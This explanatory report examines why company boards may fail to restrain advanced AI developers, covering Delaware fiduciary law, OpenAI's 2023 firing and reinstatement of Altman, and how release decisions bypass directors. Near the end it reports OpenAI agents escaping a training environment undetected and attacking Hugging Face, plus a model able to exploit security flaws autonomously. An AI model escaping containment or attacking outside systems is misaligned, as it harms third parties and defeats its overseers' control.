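# Why company boards may fail as a safeguard for advanced AI, and what has been proposed instead

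## What a board is supposed to do at an AI company

A board of directors is the small group with legal authority over a company. It sets the company's direction, approves its largest decisions, and hires and dismisses its chief executive, usually on behalf of shareholders. Some developers of advanced AI, most notably OpenAI and Anthropic, have also given the board the job of holding the company to a public mission (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit humanity), even when this costs the owners money. If executives were about to release a dangerous system because it would sell, the directors would have to stop them.

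Whether directors can do that depends partly on company law and partly on who controls the money, staff and computers the company needs. This report starts with the law because the AI companies built their unusual structures out of ordinary legal parts.

### Directors and whom they serve

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages a corporation's business itself or directs the people who do. The chief executive acts as the board's delegate, a point three governance specialists restate in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

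Shareholders normally elect directors for one-year terms, as the Delaware Court of Chancery noted in *Roven v. Cotter*, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director without giving a reason. If the company staggers its directors' terms, they usually need cause. The charter, which is the certificate of incorporation that sets out share classes, voting rights and the company's purpose, can reserve some seats for one class of shares. Only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause. A founder can therefore sell investors a claim on the profits without giving them the votes that choose the board.

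Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for the organisation. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation and keeping one's own interests out of the decision. Care means learning the material facts and reading critically what managers supply. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware judges will not second-guess directors who had no conflict of interest and took due care, even if the decision turned out badly. They intervene over a lack of care only when it amounts to gross negligence.

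The kind of organisation determines whom its directors serve. Suppose a company has a model ready that would earn a great deal, but its safety staff see a small chance that the model will seriously harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Directors of an ordinary company must seek the best outcome for shareholders that is lawful and ethical. They may well hold the model back, reasoning that a disaster would ruin the company, and the business judgment rule would protect them. But they have no clear authority to make shareholders poorer to protect outsiders, and shareholders who dislike the decision can replace them.

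Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The directors of an AI company organized as a PBC can therefore withhold a model for public safety reasons. But the statute protects a decision to release the model about as well, because directors satisfy their duty with any informed, disinterested decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. They owe no duty to the members of the public who stand to benefit or suffer. Shareholders still elect the board unless the charter provides otherwise.

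A nonprofit has no shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2025, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes. If the purpose is that AI should benefit the public, directors who released a dangerous model for the money would breach that duty. Nonprofit directors often choose their own successors, as OpenAI's have done, and the state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) supervises the charity in place of owners.

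### Why AI founders wanted directors who could refuse profit

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from Elon Musk's lawsuit and from OpenAI's own posts, contains an unusually direct statement of the idea of the board as a safeguard. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then at the startup incubator YC, wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A month later Altman proposed a governing group of five: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. A foundation would own the technology, and the five would decide how to use it whenever it was unclear what would be good for the world. Researchers would get their financial upside from YC equity, so that nobody's fortune depended on what they built. Musk agreed to all of it. By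 November the plan had become a Delaware nonprofit whose bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity.

OpenAI introduced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that did not need to generate a financial return and aimed to build value "for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). Its funders had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

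Musk and Altman wanted to build AI more responsibly than Google, controlled by Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and Facebook, controlled by Mark Zuckerberg, according to evidence from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both companies were driven by profit, but outside investors weren't forcing their founders to pursue it. Musk and Altman's distrust therefore extended to personal control as well as profit.

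*Amoral Drift* starts from an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. They consider a bidder who offers to buy a well-behaved public company and run it more profitably and less scrupulously. Each shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but a small shareholder hardly affects the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and take the higher price. Directors who expect this drop the company's scruples before a bidder can exploit them. Directors also tend to believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift. Their remedies all take power away from ordinary shareholders, and include charter provisions that bind the company to its principles, shares with unequal votes, and boards that shareholders cannot unseat.

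OpenAI and Anthropic both set up boards that investors could not simply replace. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed people who may override investors for the sake of a mission. They argue that a company that installs such guardians must believe that it should serve society at large, that directors appointed by investors will not do so, and that people who answer only to themselves will. Fried and Reiter doubt the last belief, and it does look like the weakest of the three, since a guardian may be wise and brave but the position itself gives him no reason to do the job well.

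OpenAI's founders met a version of this problem in 2017, when Musk asked for majority ownership, initial control and the chief executive role in a proposed for-profit company. Two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that his terms could leave him with absolute control of AGI (artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work). In the same email they objected to buying a chip company through Tesla, because Tesla had a duty to maximise shareholder returns, which was not OpenAI's mission. OpenAI (2024) published these messages while Musk was suing it, so the selection suits its case. Altman gave a similar account in court, saying the co-founders felt that no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

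### The capped-profit company of 2019

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had difficulty paying for computers. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that the hardware needed for AGI would cost less than $10 billion, which was still far more than donors had pledged. Musk, who had given $38 million, left the board in February 2018, and that December he wrote that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new company, OpenAI LP, which it called "capped-profit".

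OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners hold a financial stake without running it. According to Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), in *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, the general partner was a small company wholly owned by the nonprofit, and the limited partners were investors and employees. The same small company also managed a further company that OpenAI created beneath the partnership, in which Microsoft came to own 49 percent. Aprill and colleagues infer from a tax filing that the nonprofit's own financial interest was half or less. The nonprofit's board still governed the whole structure, because the nonprofit owned the company that managed the rest.

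That board had eight members in March 2019, three of them employees. OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a stake in the partnership at a time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including any decision about payouts.

The cap let first-round investors take out up to a hundred times what they had put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment would reach the cap only after it had generated $1 billion. If that stake eventually earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $2 billion. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post correcting a common misreading, notes that later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was down to single digits. With a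 cap of five times, the investor in this example would keep $50 million and the nonprofit would receive $2.95 billion.

The multiple greatly affected how much the public might one day receive. But an investor who could still make a hundredfold gain had about as much reason to press for revenue as an investor with no cap.

OpenAI told investors, in a large purple box at the top of its paperwork, that its mission came before any obligation to make a profit. In the operating agreement of the company that Microsoft part-owned, OpenAI added that it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI. A draft reply to Musk from October 2022, which OpenAI later published, even said that the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. Probably few investors took this literally. By late 2023 press reports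 valued the partnership at $80 billion to $90 billion, which suggests that investors expected a return.

### Five conditions for a working safeguard

On paper, OpenAI's board had full legal control and a duty to the public. For such a board to stop a dangerous decision, its directors must learn of the danger, be willing to act, have legal backing, enforce their own decision, and still hold their powers when they need them. If any one of these conditions fails, the board may be unable to stop the decision.

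It is hard for a board to learn of the danger, because outside directors get most of their information from the managers they supervise. Delaware law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers report. That is fair to directors, but a board can meet its legal duties and still not know of the danger. The bylaw that Altman planned in 2015 would also have depended on somebody recognising a technology as a threat to humanity and bringing it to the board.

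Willingness to act depends partly on money. In their 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they had not pushed Musk on control. Both were founders of a nonprofit, and they thought the negotiation might be the most important in history. Paying directors to be brave would not help much. A company can reward profit because it can measure profit, but Fried and Reiter point out that a goal as open-ended as benefiting society provides no measure on which to base a bonus.

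The lawyers who wrote OpenAI's 2019 contracts were most careful about legal authority. The contracts obliged the company to put its mission first. The law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) permits directors to put safety ahead of returns, but Not For Private Gain, a campaign for changes to OpenAI's later restructuring, objected that PBC directors would have no obligation to put the mission first.

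A board can be forced to reverse a decision it had the legal power to make. In 2017, Musk assured his co-founders that boards of sensible people almost never fight a "real hardcore battle" that turns on a single vote. OpenAI's directors had one in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman and then took him back within days under pressure from staff and Microsoft. *Amoral Drift* concludes that the founders had guarded against the wrong people. They had weakened shareholders but left the company dependent on scarce researchers and a large technology partner, who all had big stakes in future profits and were very hard to replace.

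A board's powers also have to last through years of fundraising rounds. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI reserved the right to update its structure "as the world changes", and it has done so. Since October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all its equity holders have owned ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

None of the five conditions guarantees good judgement. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians with secure powers may do too much as well as too little, hurting investors and setting back their own mission. They add that guardians at one or two firms will achieve little if competitors without guardians rush to take the business that the careful firms turn down. OpenAI is now a PBC, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors and can replace them. Anthropic is also a PBC, and a body of trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of its board.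 Google and Meta have no mission board and are ordinary companies except that their founders hold voting control.

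## How staff, investors and Microsoft reversed OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI had six members. Sam Altman was the chief executive, Greg Brockman was the company's president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three did not work at OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was a researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes made a majority, so the three outsiders needed Brockman or Sutskever to join them to remove Altman.

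Sutskever joined them. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, he says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. It had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those who remained were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. At the outsiders' request, he wrote a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. He did not show it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

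### Five days in November

On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman by video call at noon the next day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the firing only minutes before the public did.

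In the statement OpenAI (2023) published that day, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay in his job. He resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. McCauley testified at a trial in 2026 that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

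If Altman's memory is right, the directors wavered almost at once. He told the jury that they asked him to come back the morning after they fired him, according to the Daily Journal. This fits a text in which he asked Murati why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Sutskever also described a call that weekend between the directors and Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic's people in charge. He was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were more receptive, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly.

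By the evening of Sunday, 19 November, D'Angelo was trying to get his colleagues to agree on a compromise that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already turned down. Fortune (2023) reported that Murati had meanwhile moved to rehire Altman. The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Nadella then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

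On Monday nearly the whole staff signed a letter telling the board they would leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Fried and Reiter, relying on a newspaper report from that day, count 700 of 770 employees, while Field puts the number at more than 750. People probably kept signing after the first reports, and on either count more than nine in ten signed. Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

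On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back, and OpenAI announced it the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, though Altman regained his in March 2024. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that "we didn't lose a single employee". Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at the company, later testified that she worried the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

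### The pressure on the directors

The board kept its legal power throughout those five days. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could have outvoted him. They gave way because of what staff, investors and Microsoft were free to do in response.

OpenAI's staff had power over the board because they could leave together. A single researcher who resigns in protest loses a salary and some shares and can be replaced, but if nearly everyone resigns at once, nobody is left to hire and train replacements. A mass resignation is normally hard to organise, because each employee has to trust that the others will go too and that they will all find jobs. Microsoft solved both problems by promising a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Marc Benioff of Salesforce made a rival offer to match any OpenAI employee's pay, according to Fortune (2023), which concluded that the threat of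 a brain drain ended the standoff.

The signatures are weaker evidence of loyalty to Altman than they look, because at least one signer, Campbell, had another motive. She told the jury that she signed the threat to move to Microsoft only because she feared that staff would end up there without Altman, and that she thought Microsoft even less likely to be devoted to safety, according to a report carried by Sarkari Forms. The directors could not tell how many others had signed for the same reason, and finding out would have been a large gamble.

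Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, a venture fund, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The law firm Foley & Lardner points out that staff could not otherwise trade these shares, that the firing derailed the sale, and that Altman's return revived it. An employee who cared mainly about the sale had good reason to sign the letter threatening to move to Microsoft, since they wanted the board to give in quickly. They had little reason to actually move, because no fund would pay that price for shares in a company whose staff had left. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his own equity. He feared for the company and called his change of sides "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026).

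Thrive and other investors campaigned for Altman's return but had little leverage over the directors. They had no votes on the board, and OpenAI had warned them in writing to think of their money as something like a donation. Their best source of leverage was probably the share sale, because Thrive was the lead buyer. That pressure reached the board through the employees who hoped to sell.

Microsoft was in a much stronger position. By Nadella's account, it had invested $13 billion over three deals and built custom supercomputers for OpenAI. In return it held a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, a share of the profits, the right to place 20 of its own employees inside the company, and a say in major decisions that affected how it commercialised the technology. Microsoft did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing, because it had the computers and rights that a successor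 laboratory would need and lacked only the staff. The American Bazaar reported from Nadella's testimony that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them.

Nadella did not particularly want to use this subsidiary. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI, and GeekWire reported that he called the decision to invest a "one-way door". He had to reassure customers that their services would continue, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Musk. Fortune (2023) noted that hiring the whole staff would also have amounted to a merger of sorts and attracted antitrust regulators. Altman's return to OpenAI therefore suited Microsoft better than the plan it had announced. On the first day, Nadella had publicly declared his commitment to OpenAI and to Murati's team, while Microsoft was already pressing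 privately for Altman's return.

### When yielding serves the mission better than holding out

A threat to the company could sway the directors even though their duty was to the mission. To see why, suppose that they score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves the mission, using made-up numbers for illustration.

| Outcome | Value to the mission |
|---|---|
| The board fires the chief executive and the staff stay | 70 |
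| The board never fires him | 50 |
| The board fires him and then takes him back | 40 |
| The board holds out and the staff move to a firm with no mission board | 20 |

Taking him back scores lower than never firing him because the directors who objected to him lose their seats along the way.

Let *p* be the chance that the staff will leave if the board holds out. Holding out is then worth 70(1 − *p*) + 20*p*, or 70 − 50*p*. Directors who expect little trouble might put *p* at 0.1, so firing the chief executive looks worth 65, compared with 50 for leaving him alone. When the letter arrives, they raise *p* to 0.9, and the value of holding out drops to 25. They take him back because that is worth 40, which leaves the mission 10 points worse off than if they had not fired him.

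Directors who expected this would never fire him. If *p* is 0.9, they can get at most 40 after firing him, and they already have 50. They would fire him only if *p* were below 0.4, though once they had done so they would stand by the decision if *p* were below 0.6. The board keeps its legal power to dismiss the chief executive but never uses it, and an observer would see a company without conflict.

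The result depends heavily on where the staff would go. If they moved to a company the directors trusted, the last outcome might be worth 45. Holding out at *p* = 0.9 would then be worth 47.5, and the board should not give way. This may be part of why some directors were open to a merger with Anthropic.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director, whom Sutskever identified as Toner, replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. This is defensible for a charity meant to benefit humanity, since closing a laboratory might be the best outcome if it is dangerous enough. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law lets directors go this far at the expense of investors and employees. But closing OpenAI would have helped only if the work had stopped too, and Microsoft was offering to continue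 it with the same people. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that in November 2023 the answer was "definitely" no.

In theory a board can deter staff from threatening to quit by convincing everyone that it will never yield. Staff gain nothing by threatening directors who won't move, and OpenAI's staff would have lost their share sale by quitting. Murati seems to have believed that the directors wouldn't yield, since she texted Altman that they "don't care if everyone quits". She signed the letter anyway, and the directors gave in within two days.

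### A hollow power or a badly used one

On one reading, the board could never have won. Foley & Lardner distinguishes the directors' legal power from the actual power Altman had through his following among the staff, the support of investors and his friends across Silicon Valley. This reading is persuasive because the share sale, Microsoft's licence and OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computers all existed before 17 November, and a better press release would not have changed them.

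The other reading is that these directors could have prevailed but handled the firing badly, and there is plenty of evidence for this too. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced". Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He named other people the directors might want to interview, but he never spoke to several of them himself because it "didn't occur" to him, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing. Nadella, who could not get the directors to explain their reasons clearly, called it "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Foley & Lardner criticised the board for having no plan to communicate the decision, which left Altman's side to supply the story on social media. The employees also attacked "the process through which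 you terminated Sam Altman" in their letter, a complaint that a more careful board might have answered.

The board's most damaging mistake was probably making Murati interim chief executive without securing her public support. She had supplied much of the case against Altman. Toner testified that Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own, though Murati testified that hers had been entirely about management. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve, and did not understand that her own support would do that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." If Murati had told the staff on the first afternoon that she had raised concerns about Altman herself, she might have changed many minds.

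Some of the directors' failures resulted from keeping their plan secret. If they had consulted Microsoft and the senior staff, Altman would very likely have found out and had time to organise, which is why Sutskever kept the memo from him. But the directors could still have planned the announcement in confidence with outside lawyers and communications advisers, and prepared an account of their reasons that was more than one sentence long.

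A more capable board could probably have won this dispute, because two of OpenAI's most senior technical people initially supported the board. It might also have waited until employees had sold their shares, although directors who schedule decisions around a share sale have already given up some of their independence. It is much less clear that a capable board could win the kind of dispute OpenAI's founders designed the structure for. Most employees could have understood the 2023 directors' complaint about honesty, but directors who wanted to halt a profitable model would be asking staff to give up money because of a risk that many of them might not believe in. However, some employees joined OpenAI because of its mission and might support a safety decision more readily than they supported the removal of a popular boss, a possibility that the events of 2023 did not test.

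### Why the directors fired Altman

It is still not entirely clear how far safety concerns contributed to Altman's firing. In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board. It "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of concerns about the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. WilmerHale found that the directors had stated their reasons accurately on 17 November and had acted within their discretion. It also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or hearing Altman's side, and that his conduct did not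 require them to remove him.

OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted that OpenAI released this summary but not the report. Taylor and Summers had also joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back. Neither fact makes the findings wrong, and several findings favour the old board, but outsiders cannot check how WilmerHale reached them.

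The former directors agree about the loss of trust but describe broader concerns. McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and repeated crises that she blamed on Altman's behaviour. She added that the board's oversight was in doubt when the stakes were about to get much higher. Toner described deceit and manipulation of the board's processes, and said that directors were used to not being told things, including the launch of ChatGPT, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence".

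These accounts can be reconciled. A board that is supposed to stop a dangerous release depends on the chief executive to tell it about one, so directors can fire him for dishonesty out of concern for safety, even if they do not fear any particular product. On this reading, WilmerHale's sentence is accurate, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the dispute had nothing to do with the mission. Fried and Reiter think concern about safety was apparently at least part of the motive, though they allow that the directors may simply have disliked Altman.

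Altman told the jury he doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason for his firing. It is also unclear how much of Sutskever's memo was correct. One of its charges concerned a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever admitted under oath that he had relied on what Murati told him and did not know whether the review had taken place. The trial did not resolve these questions. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission, rather than whether the board was right to fire Altman, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

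## What directors know, and who chooses them

Ilya Sutskever was both OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, yet he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review. The outside directors were further from the work. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that he did not deal with Toner or McCauley often in 2023, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's premises about as often as the board met. Directors in that position rely on what people inside the company choose to tell them. How hard they press for more depends partly on who put them on the board and what else they own.

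### How the directors heard about ChatGPT

*All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, reports from the 2026 trial that Toner learned of OpenAI's November 2022 release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, but it helped persuade her that Altman was "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. Her account agrees with Toner's and McCauley's, though both have their own decision to defend.

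The chief executive may simply not have thought to tell the directors about ChatGPT because he expected it to be a minor release. But in that case, what they knew depended on his guess about which products would matter, and he guessed wrong about ChatGPT, which made the company famous.

McCauley told the jury that OpenAI's structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to The Mendocino Voice. She also described a "toxic culture" in which other people copied the dishonesty. If she is right, the directors could not simply turn to the CEO's deputies, as a board that distrusts its chief executive normally would.

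Mira Murati, one of those deputies, gave the most specific example. She testified that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board (separate from the board of directors), according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same episode in a section about Altman "lying to Mira" over Jason Kwon's opinion. But Murati also supplied the evidence for that section, so both accounts come from her. When asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

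David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and misled people about it. He said that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. This seems the right standard, whether or not the allegations are true, because directors who object to a skipped review only after an accident have done nothing to prevent it.

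Even if a chief executive reports test results honestly, directors may not learn how dangerous a model is, because the people who run the tests may have missed the danger themselves. Toner called making AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry" and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the internal safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

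### Release decisions that never reach a vote

In 2015, Altman planned a bylaw under which nobody could release a dangerous technology without the board's consent. OpenAI's rules for models that could cause severe harm, the *Preparedness Framework*, now let the chief executive or someone he designates make the final decision, though the board may reverse it.

The process starts with automated tests of what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in improving AI itself. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that judges whether the model has crossed OpenAI's High or Critical threshold and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The panel can ask for more testing, or recommend release or stronger safeguards. Its recommendation then goes to the chief executive, who may accept whatever risk remains.

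OpenAI's chief executive (or his delegate) appoints the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say on the group's decisions. He can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and can demand reports.

These rules do not require a board vote on any release, even of a Critical model. Several less obvious decisions are also made below board level. The panel decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework at all. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it admits this publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise. The directors' approval is not among the conditions. Changes to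 the framework also go from the panel to the chief executive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, gives the committee a slightly larger role, because OpenAI must present material changes to that document to the committee "for oversight".

The power to reverse a release is a much weaker safeguard than the power to approve one. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, or undo a cyberattack. A Critical model may also be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it, so OpenAI requires safeguards for such models during development.

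In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already begun rewriting its safety framework as Astra approached the threshold. In November, *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) still described Altman or his delegate as the person who decides. It is less clear who decides at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate for the board to decide such questions in Anthropic's prospectus.

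There is a good case for delegating most of these decisions. The framework can apply to incremental updates and new features as well as new models, and part-time directors who had to vote on every one would soon approve whatever executives proposed. The case for delegating is much weaker for Critical models. OpenAI has designated only one so far, and a required vote would at least ensure that directors heard about such a model before its release.

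Even then, the directors would hear a version relayed by several people. If a researcher notices something alarming, the concern has to go from the researcher to the people who write the test report, then to the panel, then to the chief executive, and then to the directors. If people pass on four out of five serious concerns at each of these four steps, about 41 percent (0.8⁴) reach the directors. This can happen without anyone lying, because each person summarises, drops what looks minor and softens what looks awkward. OpenAI also asks the panel to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks, which is sensible advice but may discourage an objection that would delay a launch.

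The last step, informing the board, is probably the weakest. OpenAI made its safety committee an independent board oversight committee, as it announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). But Peters reported in The Verge that the committee would "be briefed by company leadership" on safety evaluations for major releases, so its information about a decision comes from the executives who want that decision upheld.

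Some concerns never reach the board because nobody is there to raise them. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by campaigners critical of the company, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years: Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness. Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work, and OpenAI let members of AGI Readiness look for other jobs in the company. Rosie Campbell, one of those members, left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do.

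The same campaigners describe an incident that became public in July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a training environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They say OpenAI did not detect the escape, in which case its managers could not have told the board about it.

### Who picks the directors

OpenAI's nonprofit directors have chosen their own successors, so whoever is on the board when a seat opens shapes the future board. A chief executive who is also a director can help choose his own supervisors and can try to remove one.

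In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever considered this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and, at least at one point, supported the idea. According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley testified that Altman lied to another director about McCauley's intention to remove Toner. One can think Toner's article was unwise, since directors of any company would be annoyed if a colleague publicly praised a competitor, and still object to a chief executive misleading directors about who should supervise him.

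Altman himself selected OpenAI's current board, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), which reports an interview with Jesse Fried. That seems to overstate his control over the 2023 settlement, which left D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it for several months. But the old directors had little bargaining power by then, and it is hard to believe that anyone Altman firmly opposed would have joined. Fried told Gioino that the present directors are "probably not going to do anything crazy", which is good news for investors but less reassuring for anyone relying on the board to refuse the chief executive something he badly wants.

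Recent board appointees come from both banking and AI safety. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the custody bank BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interprets this as preparation for a stock market listing. In September, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, joined the Foundation's board. He is also a nonvoting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* treats his appointment as a public relations move after the Hugging Face incident. That may be right, but the motive for appointing him doesn't limit the questions he can ask.

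Social ties are harder to deal with than appointments. During Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked him about a chain of connections from Toner to a competitor. Toner was associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation associated with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever had only "vague knowledge" of the first link. The questions suggested that Toner favoured Anthropic, but the connections are weak evidence of that, and Sutskever gave no evidence that they affected her vote. They could still have hurt the board's credibility, because the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic the weekend after they fired Altman.

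Zilis had ties to a co-founder who later started a competing AI company. People who know enough about advanced AI to supervise a laboratory often have friends, former colleagues or funders at other laboratories. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave directors who knew little about AI and depended even more on what executives told them.

### Directors' outside interests

The trial also produced evidence about investments that executives and directors held in companies doing business with OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* gathers the main cases.

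| Company | Interest | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, which makes AI chips | Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own equity | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the restructuring of October 2025 |
| Helion Energy, which is developing nuclear fusion | Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying electricity |
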